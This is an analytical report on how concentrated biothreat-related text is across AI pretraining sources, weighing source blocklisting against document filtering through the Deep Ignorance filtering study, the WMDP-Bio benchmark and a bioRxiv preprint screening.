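# Where biothreat text sits in AI training data: specialist sources or the wider web

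## Biothreat text, web corpora and two measures of concentration

A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a collection of hundreds of millions or billions of documents. Most are web pages, and developers add scientific papers, computer code and reference works. A few of these documents could help someone cause biological harm. Developers who want a model to lack that knowledge can remove the documents before training. They can either use software to classify every document by its content, or exclude whole sources, such as a journal, a repository or a web domain, without checking individual documents.

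Leaving out whole sources takes little effort, but it works only if the dangerous text is in a few of them. If it is spread thinly across ordinary web pages, no list of sources will catch much of it. No published study has measured which is true of a full corpus. Part of the difficulty is that "concentrated" can mean either that a few sources hold most of the dangerous text in a corpus or that dangerous text makes up a large share of what those sources publish. A group of journals might hold most of a corpus's dangerous text even though almost none of what they print is dangerous.

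### How developers build a corpus

Web corpora usually start from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives a similar total of 2.14 billion pages, from 40.2 million hosts (full server names, such as en.wikipedia.org) under 33.1 million registered domains (the shorter names that somebody owns, such as wikipedia.org). That is about 65 pages per domain on average. About a third of the pages had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so a blocklist of domains should last longer than a blocklist of single pages, which would go out of date quickly.

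Raw crawls need a good deal of processing before they can be used for training. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus made from twelve years of Common Crawl snapshots. Its builders extracted the main text of each page, kept the English pages and removed exact copies, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. They then applied a blocklist of web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, which left 39.1 billion. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-language model, describes such blocklists as common practice against low-quality or potentially harmful sources, usually before text extraction. Since excluding sources is already routine, biology sources could be added to a blocklist without new tools.

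Selecting for quality often removes far more text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the training data were chosen for OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. The web portion is the top tenth, as scored by a quality classifier, of a crawl that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated. Such a classifier may favour technical prose or discard it, and either changes the mix of sources. A concentration measured in a raw crawl therefore need not hold for the text a model is trained on.

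Developers supplement web pages with collections of known origin. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools and data for model builders, lists biomedical text from PubMed (the main index of biomedical literature), legal documents, code and out-of-copyright books among the usual additions. The OLMo 2 mix has six parts besides general web pages: academic papers, arXiv preprints, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, encyclopedia text, and general code. The same paper could enter such a mix twice, once in a collection of papers and once as a web page that someone else posted.

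A developer has some facts about a document before anyone reads it. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to querying the crawl, describes an index of web pages with one row per page. Each row gives the page's host, language, file type and fetch result, and a simple query can select every page from a chosen domain without opening any of them. For a document from an added collection, the developer has the dataset's name and, if the document is a paper, often a bibliographic record that names the journal.

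*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers indirect evidence of how much such labels reveal about content. Its experiments gave models the web address of each page along with its text. Host names and full addresses helped about equally, while the suffix alone (.org and the like) helped less. Scrambled codes worked just as well as real host names, so the benefit came from identifying which pages shared a host, not from the wording of the name. Pages that share a host therefore resemble one another, at least in the broad ways that help training. The experiments did not test whether this resemblance extends to a hazard found in perhaps one document in ten thousand.

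### What counts as biothreat text

Biothreat text is text whose content could materially help someone obtain, make or use a biological weapon. Neither a document's vocabulary nor its writer's intention determines whether it qualifies. A news report of an outbreak may name a pathogen in every paragraph without giving any material help, while the methods section of a legitimate paper on a treatment may give some.

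Whether a document counts as biothreat text is a judgement that depends on who the imagined reader is and what else that reader could easily find. Any count of such documents therefore depends on a chosen threshold, and two competent teams could get different totals from the same corpus.

A second obstacle is that publishing a collection of truly hazardous documents, so that others could check the count, would give attackers a reading list. Public research instead uses proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is not itself dangerous but is close to knowledge that is. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the proxy that most of this research now uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose biology part is called WMDP-Bio. The paper divides biological knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general biology, which a model should keep, and the highest is direct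 instructions for weapons, which the benchmark leaves out. The questions come from the expert-level knowledge in between.

A piece of knowledge could qualify for that band in three ways. It could be a precursor, which a person must learn before the dangerous part, so a model without it would lack much of what follows. It could be a neighbour, close to a sensitive topic but outside it. Or it could be a component, one piece of a harmful whole. In their examples, Li and colleagues use biology only for precursors, and draw on chemistry and computer security for the other two.

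WMDP-Bio is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Academics and consultants first drew up a threat model, an account of the stages an attacker would have to go through, and then wrote questions on what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Two further experts judged whether each biology or chemistry question gave away anything sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against American export-control rules. The 2024 paper gives the number of biology questions as 1,520; *ICCU* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives the current figure as 1,273.

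Li and colleagues tested whether the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge, using 122 biology questions that the screening had removed as too sensitive to publish. They applied unlearning, a form of further training that tries to erase chosen knowledge, to two open models. Accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in one model and from 76.3% to 30.9% in the other, where guessing gives 25%. Before and after unlearning, both models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that a model weak on the proxy is also weak on somewhat more hazardous material, but it is not independent evidence, because the same project produced both sets of questions by the same process. The test also measured only what a model can answer, so it leaves open whether proxy text and hazardous text sit in the same parts of a corpus.

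WMDP-Bio scores also have a weakness, because a model can score well above chance without having learned much biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study that removed proxy text from training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right.

The benchmark comes with two collections of PubMed papers, which matter more than its questions for tracing where biothreat text comes from. The "forget" set holds the papers the experts used to write the questions, 24,453 by O'Brien and colleagues' count. The "retain" set, with 66,360 papers, represents the biology a model should keep. To make it, Li and colleagues sampled papers across general biology, left out everything in the forget set and then used keywords to drop papers on the benchmark's own topics. Large bodies of text that experts have sorted into proxy and non-proxy are scarce,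 and researchers can discuss this one fairly openly because the knowledge is not unsafe in itself, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, a shorter account from the research group behind the filtering study.

But the forget set cannot show where proxy knowledge sits, because it was built entirely from scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge may well be most common in papers but could also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. Li and colleagues, describing the benchmark, similarly say that some of its topic areas consist mainly of knowledge a low-skilled person could get from routine online sources. A classifier trained only on the forget set will tend to flag documents that resemble papers, so a map of those documents will be skewed towards specialist sources.

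### Coverage and density

Suppose that a corpus contains H hazardous documents in all. Take some source, or group of sources, with n documents, of which h are hazardous. Two fractions describe it:

- Coverage = h / H, the share of all the hazardous documents in the corpus that the source holds.
- Density = h / n, the share of the source's own documents that are hazardous.

Coverage measures the benefit of blocking the source, as far as counting documents can, and density determines how many benign documents are lost for each hazardous one removed. Blocking removes h hazardous documents and n − h benign ones, so this ratio is (n − h) / h. Dividing top and bottom by n turns it into (1 − density) / density. Blocking therefore removes one benign document for each hazardous one at a density of one half, and 99 at a density of 1%.

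A high value of one fraction does not bring a high value of the other. If the whole corpus has N documents, a line of algebra gives

density = coverage × (H / N) ÷ (n / N).

Here H / N is the hazardous share of the whole corpus, which is tiny, and n / N is the source's share of the corpus. Density is high only when n / N is about as small as H / N. Because h cannot exceed H, density cannot exceed H / n, even with full coverage.

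The following example uses invented figures, not estimates of real data. A corpus has 1 billion documents, of which 100,000, or one in 10,000, are hazardous. Specialist sources, meaning those devoted mainly to science or medicine, hold 20 million of the documents, including 70,000 of the hazardous ones. A core within these sources, perhaps a few narrow journals and collections, holds 100,000 documents, including 20,000 hazardous ones.

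| Part of the invented corpus | Documents | Hazardous | Coverage | Density | Benign documents lost per hazardous one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Specialist sources outside the core | 19.9 million | 50,000 | 50% | 0.25% | 397 |
| All specialist sources | 20 million | 70,000 | 70% | 0.35% | about 285 |
| Everything else | 980 million | 30,000 | 30% | 0.003% | about 32,700 |

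Specialist sources make up 2% of the corpus but hold 70% of its biothreat text, so the hazard is concentrated when measured by coverage. Yet 99.65% of what a block on those sources removes is benign. Even if they held every hazardous document in the corpus, the density of hazardous documents in them would be only 0.5%, and a block would still remove 199 benign documents for each hazardous one. The block would also remove all the specialist science and medicine in the corpus.

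Blocking the core removes four benign documents for each hazardous one. Many developers would accept that ratio, but doing so leaves 80,000 hazardous documents in place. The second row of the table is the relevant one for a developer who has blocked the core and is deciding whether to block the other specialist sources too. That step removes 397 benign documents for each additional hazardous one, more than the average of 285 suggests.

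A source can also have high density but low coverage. A website with ten pages, nine of them hazardous, has a density of 90% but holds only 0.009% of all hazardous pages. Blocking it would remove just one harmless page but leave almost all the hazardous pages in the corpus.

Density is also easier to measure than coverage. A random sample from one source is enough to estimate density, and in the invented specialist sources a sample of 3,000 documents would contain about ten hazardous ones. Coverage requires H, which includes hazardous documents in the long tail, the very many domains that each contribute a few pages. Any claim that a set of sources holds most of the biothreat text therefore depends on an estimate of how much lies outside that set. In "everything else", a reader would go through about 33,000 documents to find one hazardous one, and a small error in the estimated rate would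 change coverage substantially. If the true rate in those 980 million documents were one in 10,000, they would hold 98,000 hazardous documents instead of 30,000, and the coverage of the specialist sources would drop from 70% to 42%.

### Documents, tokens or facts

So far the unit has been the document, which is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. Models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and documents vary greatly in length. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model in the OLMo series, gives both counts. Web pages supply 4.51 trillion tokens (76.1% of the mix) in 3.15 billion documents, and science PDFs supply 805 billion tokens (13.6%) in 83.8 million documents. The mix has about 5.6 web tokens for every science token but about 38 web pages for every science PDF, because the average science PDF has some 9,600 tokens and the average web page about 1,400.

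If documents in the invented corpus have those lengths, and hazardous documents are as long as other documents in the same source, the specialist sources cover 70% of hazardous documents but about 94% of hazardous tokens. A specialist source can also have a smaller share of tokens than of documents. In the 50-billion-token mix that O'Brien and colleagues used for the last phase of training their models, a collection of academic papers made up 35% of the documents but 22.9% of the tokens. Its entries average under 400 tokens, closer to the length of an abstract than a full paper. Whether a collection's share rises or falls when measured in tokens therefore depends on how it stores its papers.

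The count also depends on how duplicates are handled. More than three quarters of the documents that went into *CuraWeb* were exact duplicates. If many sites reprint a hazardous page, every copy is counted until deduplication reduces the exact copies to one. A check for exact matches misses near-copies, such as those with a changed header or a shortened ending.

The distinct fact is the unit closest to the actual concern, which is whether a model can still learn something hazardous from the documents that remain. Suppose the invented corpus contains 1,000 separate hazardous facts. Specialist sources state 900 of them, ordinary pages state 500, and 400 appear in both. Measured by facts, the specialist sources have a coverage of 90%, which is higher than their coverage by documents. But blocking them removes only the 500 facts that appear nowhere else, so the model can still learn the other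 half. Removing a source takes away all the documents and tokens it holds, but only the facts that no other source states. Facts are also by far the hardest unit to count, because someone must decide when two passages state the same one.

### What counts as one source

The answer also depends on how large a unit counts as a "source". A registered domain can be very large. In Common Crawl's index, all the blogs on one big hosting service fall under a single domain, whatever their authors write about, and a scientific publisher's domain may carry hundreds of journals. If the invented core were three journals on such a domain, its density of 20% would be hidden in the publisher's average, and someone working from a list of domains would never see it. A list of journals would find the core on the publisher's site but miss the copies of its papers on university pages and in repositories. Excluding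 whole datasets has the same gap, because a developer can drop a collection of papers with one line in a configuration file and the web crawl will still bring some of them back.

Defining sources more narrowly makes higher densities possible, because a developer can separate a specialist journal from its broad publisher. But each source then holds fewer documents, so its measured density is less reliable. If a site has ten pages and one is flagged, the site might be a real source of trouble or the classifier might have made an error. At the limit, every document is its own source with a density of zero or one, and blocking those with a density of one removes no benign documents. But someone then has to read every document to find out which to block, which is the work that source exclusion was meant to save.

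## Where one large filtering run found its flagged documents

O'Brien and colleagues ran a filter over all of the roughly 500 million documents in a training corpus and published the share it flagged in each part. Their study is the closest so far to a map of biothreat text in a full corpus, although it covers proxy knowledge, and only coarsely. When it appeared in August 2025, some companies had also reported filtering their training data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none had described a method or said how much was removed.

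The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to know whether a model that had never read biothreat text would still lack that knowledge after someone later tried to teach it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The data on where the flagged documents came from was a by-product, presented in one chart and a few pages of samples in an appendix.

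### The corpus and the models

The team trained its models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from 409,935,485 documents in a deduplicated version of DCLM, an English web corpus selected for quality. The last 50 billion tokens formed a later stage, often called annealing, in which developers give a model a richer mix of text. The published counts for that stage are below, along with shares and average lengths calculated from them.

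| Part of the later stage | Documents | Share of documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (DCLM, not used in the web stage) | 20.5 million | 23% | 25.00 billion | 1,220 |
| Tasks written as instructions with answers (FLAN) | 28.6 million | 32% | 8.43 billion | 294 |
| Academic papers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research | 31.1 million | 35% | 11.45 billion | 368 |
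| Wikipedia | 6.2 million | 7% | 3.68 billion | 596 |
| StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 2.5 million | 3% | 1.41 billion | 569 |
| Science questions and answers (Camel) | 60,000 | under 0.1% | 0.03 billion | about 500 |
| Total as published | 89.1 million | | 50 billion | 561 |

The team put more scientific text in this mix than the similar mix for OLMo 2 has, because it needed an unfiltered model that knew enough proxy biology for filtering to make a visible difference. The mix is therefore not a neutral sample of what developers use. Paper records make up about 6% of the documents across both stages. If a developer used twice as many papers, papers would make up a larger share of the flagged documents, even though the papers and web pages themselves were no different.

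### How the filter works

The filter starts with a keyword blocklist. The team took 15,231 papers from the WMDP-Bio forget set and had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract the scientific terms from each. The same model then judged whether each term, on its own, related to biological risk. The team dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of them.

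The last cut kept a term if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, so up to 60% could come from harmless biology. Much of the list is therefore ordinary laboratory vocabulary.

A document classifier can then check each flagged document again. The team used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, and trained it on 198,184 labelled documents to score text from 0 to 1. It reads long documents in chunks, and one chunk above the threshold is enough to remove the whole document. The usual threshold was 0.0105, chosen because it removed about 5% of the later stage. This very low threshold fits the team's stated preference for removing too much over missing something.

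O'Brien and colleagues combined these steps in several ways. Their strong filter removes every document the keywords flag, in both stages. Their weak filter does the same in the web stage, but in the later stage removes only those the classifier also flags. Their extra-weak filter uses both steps in both stages and raises the threshold to 0.5.

The team tested the keyword list on labelled documents that had not been used to build it. The list caught 98.02% of the proxy documents (its recall) in a set made from the WMDP collections, and 98.21% after the team added labelled web pages. Of the documents it flagged, 58.28% were proxy documents (its precision) in the original set and 44.02% in the expanded one.

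The recall figure is weak evidence that the filter catches hazardous web pages. Every web page in the test came from a batch that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. Adding these 1,027 guaranteed hits to the 9,782 other proxy documents in the test accounts exactly for the small rise in recall (arithmetic). The test could not include a page that explains something hazardous in plain words, with fewer than two listed terms. Such a page would probably get past the filter too, because Llama was asked for terms that are rare or absent outside scientific literature.

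The precision figures overstate how well the filter works on web text, because over a third of the documents in the larger test were proxy, far more than in any real corpus. The training labels give a better figure. The team had Llama judge about 75,000 web documents that the keywords had flagged, with instructions to count borderline cases as proxy. Even by that generous standard, Llama labeled only 8,538 of them proxy, or 11.4% (calculated from these counts), so nearly nine in ten keyword hits on the web were false alarms.

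O'Brien and colleagues give no such figures for the classifier. They did not measure either step on the training corpus itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since the filtered models did so badly on WMDP-Bio.

### What the filtered models no longer knew

Models trained on the filtered corpus scored well below the unfiltered one on proxy biology and about the same on general knowledge.

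| Accuracy | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP-Bio questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| Robust subset of WMDP-Bio | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| WMDP-Bio without the options in view | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge, average of four tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

The robust subset has the 868 questions that remained after the team removed 405 that three other language models all answered correctly from the answer options alone. The version without options has 1,076 questions and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer when the prompt contains only the question. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on the robust subset, and nearly all of it on the version without options.

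This supports the claim about recall only for text that resembles the forget set. The benchmark's questions and the filter's keywords both came from those papers, so the benchmark matches the filter unusually well. A filter that caught most paper-like proxy text would probably produce low scores even if it missed a great deal of plainer text.

Filtering shrinks the corpus, so the filtered models made slightly more than one pass through the remaining documents to keep the number of training tokens the same for every model. Under the weak filter, the team also filled the later stage with documents that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These were largely benign biology and kept the share of scientific text about the same, so the weakly filtered model did not do worse simply because it had seen less science. The replacement text does not explain that model's higher general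 score, nearly all of which comes from a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Replacing documents this way also requires telling benign documents from proxy ones within the same source, and a developer who blocks the whole source has no documents from it to put back.

The effect of filtering was fairly durable. When the team trained the filtered models further on the forget set, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, they resisted this training better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But filtering limits only what a model can answer unaided. Filtered models did well when the prompt included a paper's abstract that contained the answer, and no defence the team tried withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

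### How many documents the filter flagged

The percentages in this table's second and third columns are published figures. Everything else, including the counts, is calculated. The last column gives the highest possible rate because it assumes that every document flagged in the later stage was a paper.

| Filter | Flagged in the web stage | Flagged in the later stage | Highest possible share of papers flagged |
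|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) | 27% |
| Weak | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 4.96% (4.4 million) | 14% |
| Extra-weak | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) | 6% |

Under the strong filter, at least 80% of all flagged documents were web pages and at most 19% were papers. This difference is mostly due to size, since the web stage alone has 13 times as many documents as the paper collection.

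The filter flagged a higher share of papers than of web pages, but at most 27%, about three times the web rate. The true figure must be lower, because the later stage also contains web pages. If the filter flagged those at the same 8.42% rate as in the web stage, they account for 1.7 million of the 8.3 million flagged documents in that stage. That leaves at most 21% of the papers flagged, or two and a half times the web rate.

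With the extra-weak filter, which removes only what the classifier scores above 0.5, the highest possible rate for papers is about six times the web rate, and papers could make up as much as 32% of all flagged documents. For the later stage as a whole, the ratio to the web rate rises from 1.1 to 2.1. The clearest cases of proxy knowledge may be more concentrated in papers than the doubtful ones, or the classifier may simply give higher scores to text that reads like a paper. These numbers are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

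Document length also affects the comparison. Two keywords anywhere in a document are enough to flag it, so longer documents are more likely to be flagged, and the average web page has over three times as many tokens as the average paper record. Per token, scientific text probably contains more of these keywords than the document rates suggest. However, if flagged documents were of average length for their source, papers made up a smaller share of flagged tokens than of flagged documents, at most 7% under the strong filter.

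### Most of the papers were probably abstracts

Most records in the training collection of papers must be abstracts, unless somebody cut the papers into pieces. The records average only 368 tokens, compared with about 9,600 for the science PDFs in the Olmo 3 mix. If full papers in the collection were as long as those PDFs, they could make up no more than 4% of the records, even if all the others were empty. The two flagged papers that O'Brien and colleagues print as samples each consist of a title and an abstract. In the forget set, by contrast, two passes through 24,453 papers came to 305 million tokens, or about 6,200 per paper, which is the length of a full text.

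This matters for judging concentration because an abstract reports what researchers found and usually only hints at how they did it. The practical detail that could materially help someone is more likely to be in the methods section. So the flagged rate of at most 27% roughly measures how many abstracts are on suspicious topics. A corpus with full papers would give the keyword list far more text to match, and each flagged paper would contain more that a model could learn.

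O'Brien and colleagues also compared the flagged documents with the expert-picked papers in the forget set. They took the 80,000 flagged documents from the later stage with the highest classifier scores. They then trained the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on 150 million tokens of this text and, separately, on 150 million tokens of the forget set. The forget set raised WMDP-Bio scores more, especially when the models weren't shown the answer options. It had an advantage because the questions came from its papers. Still, even the highest-scoring flagged documents held less of the tested knowledge per token, and a typical flagged document presumably holds even less.

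### What the flagged documents were

The breakdown by source covers only the later stage. O'Brien and colleagues report that the vast majority of documents flagged at that stage came from Semantic Scholar, and the caption of their chart names web pages as the other main source. This fits the estimate above of up to 6.6 million papers against 1.7 million web pages. The chart doesn't allow a more exact breakdown because it has no counts and each step up its scale means ten times as many documents.

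The team also read several random documents from each source. Flagged papers were commonly on biomedicine, public health or virology. Among flagged web pages, the likely true hits were often also scientific papers or similar text. One of the two printed web samples summarises a journal article on transplant rejection. If this pattern holds more widely, the division between "web" and "papers" in the counts is partly artificial, because some flagged web pages are specialist text collected by a crawl. The sample is far too small to estimate what share of flagged web pages this describes, and the breakdown does not separate them by domain. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents as a precaution, so sorting them by domain would require running the filter again.

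The other web sample is a news story about oil prices that mentions a new variant of the Covid-19 virus. The typical false positive on the web was a page like this one, that discussed the pandemic's economic or social effects and had no technical content. Wikipedia had the same problem, and its samples include an article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. These documents passed both steps of the weak filter, so the classifier did not reliably correct the keyword list's mistakes.

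The team had partly anticipated this and instructed Llama, when extracting keywords, to leave out words that the pandemic had made common. But a news report can easily use two other virology terms in passing. The team also instructed Llama, when labelling web pages, to lean towards "proxy" for technical text about Covid, and with a threshold near 0.01, the classifier could flag text that only faintly resembled pages with that label.

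Most flagged StackExchange documents were probably false positives, and one printed sample is a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied. In FLAN, the filter removed a set of French translation exercises that mention drought monitoring. The classifier had trained only on English, which may be why it handled translations badly. Most of the flagged Camel documents did concern biology related to the proxy topics, but both printed samples are about medical research, one on cancer and one on an antibiotic.

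None of the samples printed for any source looks like it would materially help an attacker. This is unsurprising if truly hazardous documents are rare, but it means the flagged counts measure how much text is related to biothreats. O'Brien and colleagues say the false-positive rate is likely high.

### A filter that learned from papers

Every keyword came from a scientific paper. Of the classifier's 67,517 proxy training examples, 15,231 were papers from the forget set and another 45,801 were rewritten versions of such papers. Together these make up 90% of the proxy examples, enough to skew the filter towards flagging papers.

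The team knew of the problem and took three steps to reduce it. It had a Llama model rewrite each proxy paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, so the classifier would see the same knowledge in other forms. It added text on computer security, economics, physics, chemistry and law as harmless examples, which should stop the classifier from treating technical prose in general as a warning sign. It also included the web pages that Llama had labelled.

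These steps probably made the classifier better at judging the documents it received, but they do little about documents that never reached it. The instructions for rewriting lectures and articles were to keep all technical terms, so the new versions changed the format much more than the vocabulary. The labelled web pages came only from pages the keyword list had already flagged. More than nine tenths of the documents in the web stage, 375 million, had too few keywords to be flagged, and no one sampled them to see what they contained.

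Any estimate of the filter's coverage depends on how much proxy text the unflagged documents contain, which is unknown. If Llama's 11.4% applies to all the keyword hits in the web stage, about 3.9 million of them are proxy documents. If just one in a hundred unflagged documents also contained proxy knowledge, that would add 3.75 million, and the filter would have caught about half of the total. The study doesn't rule this out. That rate may well be too high, since expert-level biology is hard to write without technical terms, but checking a random sample of a few thousand unflagged pages would have given a much firmer answer.

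The known errors also bias the flagged counts in opposite directions. The filter learned from papers, which makes specialist sources look more important than they are, while pandemic news makes the hazard look more widely spread across ordinary sites than it is. There is no reason to think these errors cancel out, so the counts are not a safe upper or lower limit on how concentrated the proxy text is.

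### What the filtering cost

Filtering the documents took little compute compared with training. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building the filter and running both of its steps over both stages took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% of that. The weak filter, which skips the classifier in the web stage, took 0.61%. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

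Preparing labels and rewritten documents with Llama used about two thirds of the 0.83% of training compute (arithmetic). Running the classifier on the flagged documents used only a quarter of a percent. If the classifier had read every document in the corpus instead of just the keyword hits, it would have used roughly 3%, assuming flagged documents were of average length. That would remove the dependence on keywords, though the classifier would still have learned mainly from papers. The percentages should fall for larger models, because training takes more compute per token as a model grows, while the classifier stays the same size.

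So blocking whole sources saves a developer little computing, but it may save more on expert labels. O'Brien and colleagues relied on the WMDP collections. Making those collections and the benchmark's questions, across all subjects, cost over $200,000. The computing contract covering all of the study's training runs came to $476,000.

### No model had only one kind of source filtered

A count of flagged documents shows where they are, but a developer deciding which sources to block would rather know which ones a model learns from. O'Brien and colleagues came close to testing this. Their full table of results compares an unfiltered model with four filtered models, which cover every combination of keywords alone or keywords plus classifier in the web stage and in the later stage. The unfiltered model averaged 39.66% across the robust questions and the version without options, while the four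 filtered models averaged between 29.90% and 30.97%.

But all four had both stages filtered, so the drop of about nine points cannot be divided between web pages and papers. The papers may account for nearly all of it, or the model might have learned just as much from the web pages alone, which supplied over 90% of the training tokens.

Among the four models, when the web stage was filtered by keywords alone, adding the classifier to the later stage kept 47% of the documents the keywords had flagged there in the training data. The average score rose by only half a point, which could be noise, so those documents evidently added little of the knowledge the benchmark tests.

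Separating the sources would take two more models, one with the filter applied only to web pages and one with it applied only to papers. The team has released filtered and unfiltered copies of its models from the end of the web stage, so each new model would need training only on the later stage's 50 billion tokens. If filtering the papers alone lowered scores nearly as much as filtering everything, that would be good evidence for concentration in the sense that matters most to a developer. The result would still need careful interpretation, because the papers come at the end of training in these runs, and a model might retain more of the text it was trained on last.

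## How much of a specialist collection is flagged: bioRxiv and CORD-19

O'Brien and colleagues filtered a whole corpus, but their published figures give no exact density of hazardous text for any one specialist source. Two smaller screenings come closer, because each reported what share of a single collection of papers a filter flagged. One covered bioRxiv, a server where biologists post preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed), and the other covered CORD-19, a set of coronavirus papers that several American institutions put together during the pandemic. Neither screening tried to count hazardous text outside its own collection, so both are evidence only about density.

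### The bioRxiv screening

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for dual-use research of concern (DURC). This is the government policy term for legitimate life-science research that could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. The study is mainly about how preprint servers should handle such work, but it also proposes using its method to clean training corpora.

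Sharma and colleagues began with a keyword search, using terms from the 2024 US policy on dual-use research and from the control list of the Australia Group, a forum of governments that coordinate their export controls. The search kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. The researchers wanted this step to catch too much rather than too little, and they expected the next step to discard most papers that only mention a listed term in passing.

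Sharma and colleagues took the 1,000 most recent of the 2,361 preprints and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score each title and abstract on 17 criteria. Nine criteria follow the DURC categories of the 2024 policy, and three follow its rules on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). The researchers wrote the other five, called governance criteria, to measure how much sensitive technical detail an abstract reveals. The model scored each criterion three times, using whole numbers from 0 to 5, with the criteria in a different order each time so that the order would not sway the result. The final score is the average of the three. A preprint was flagged if its average reached 3 on any criterion.

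GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. Of these, 114 met at least one DURC criterion, 142 met at least one PEPP criterion and 53 met at least one governance criterion. Both DURC and PEPP criteria were met by 56 preprints, and 13 met all three kinds. In total, 200 preprints met DURC or PEPP criteria, so the other 32 were flagged on the governance criteria alone. Those 32 flags are the weakest, because Sharma and colleagues have not validated the governance criteria against any outside standard and advise treating the scores as preliminary.

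A score of 3 is also fairly easy to reach. Under the model's instructions, evidence is direct if the abstract reports a worrying method or result, and contextual if the design of the experiment only implies one. A 3 requires clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence, and only a 4 requires direct evidence. So a preprint can be flagged for something its abstract never states. One of the PEPP criteria requires only that the research involve a pathogen that could spread widely among people, and a vaccine study could easily meet it. The flags identify work that a biosafety committee might want to look at, which is a much larger category than biothreat text. Sharma and colleagues say they do not consider the flagged preprints dangerous.

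At a threshold score of 3, the most common DURC criterion applied to 3.5% of the 1,000 preprints and the next most common to 3.1%. These shares dropped sharply at higher thresholds, and most individual scores were zero. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the most serious content is in a small subset of preprints. They make a stronger claim in their abstract, where they write that dual-use knowledge in titles and abstracts often exceeds "established risk thresholds". The only threshold they apply is their own cut-off of 3, and more than three quarters of the preprints they scored fell below it, even though a keyword search had already selected them.

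The paper is unreliable on which kinds of DURC are most common, because it labels them inconsistently. Criterion D4 is "altered host range" in the main figure and in the appendix's definitions, but "enhanced transmissibility" in the table that reports agreement between runs. Most of the other DURC labels differ too. The totals do not depend on the labels, so the mismatch does not affect the count of 232.

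### From 232 preprints to a share of the server

If the 1,000 scored preprints are typical of all 2,361 keyword hits, GPT-4.1 would flag about 548 of the 2,361. That is 1.04% of the collection's 52,713 preprints, assuming GPT-4.1 would flag none of those without a keyword hit. Leaving out the whole collection would then remove about 95 unflagged preprints for each flagged one.

The next table repeats the calculation for looser and stricter definitions of "flagged". The 200 in the third row and everything to the right of the second column are calculated.

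| What counts as flagged | Out of the 1,000 scored | Scaled to all 2,361 keyword hits | Share of the collection | Other preprints lost per flagged one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any keyword hit | 1,000 | 2,361 | 4.48% | 21 |
| A score of 3 on any criterion | 232 | 548 | 1.04% | 95 |
| A score of 3 on DURC or PEPP | 200 | 472 | 0.90% | 111 |
| A score of 3 on DURC | 114 | 269 | 0.51% | 195 |
| A score of 3 on both DURC and PEPP | 56 | 132 | 0.25% | 398 |
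| A score of 3 on all three kinds | 13 | 31 | 0.06% | about 1,700 |

These figures are rough because the 1,000 were the newest hits, not a random sample, so they reflect whatever biologists were working on in the last months of the period. If an outbreak had drawn many laboratories to one pathogen, the newest hits would yield more flags than the older ones. This probably does not change the order of magnitude. If GPT-4.1 had flagged the remaining 1,361 at half the rate of the newest 1,000, the flagged share of the collection would be 0.74%, or one flagged preprint for every 134 others. At twice the rate, it would be 1.64%, or one for every 60 others.

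A bigger problem, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody read past the titles and abstracts. The 1% is therefore a share of abstracts with worrying subjects, like the flagged share of paper records in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus. The share of full papers that would help an attacker could be much lower, or it could be higher if papers with harmless-sounding abstracts contain detailed protocols.

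Experts did not check the labels on any large scale, so GPT-4.1's judgement is the only evidence that a flagged preprint was flagged correctly.

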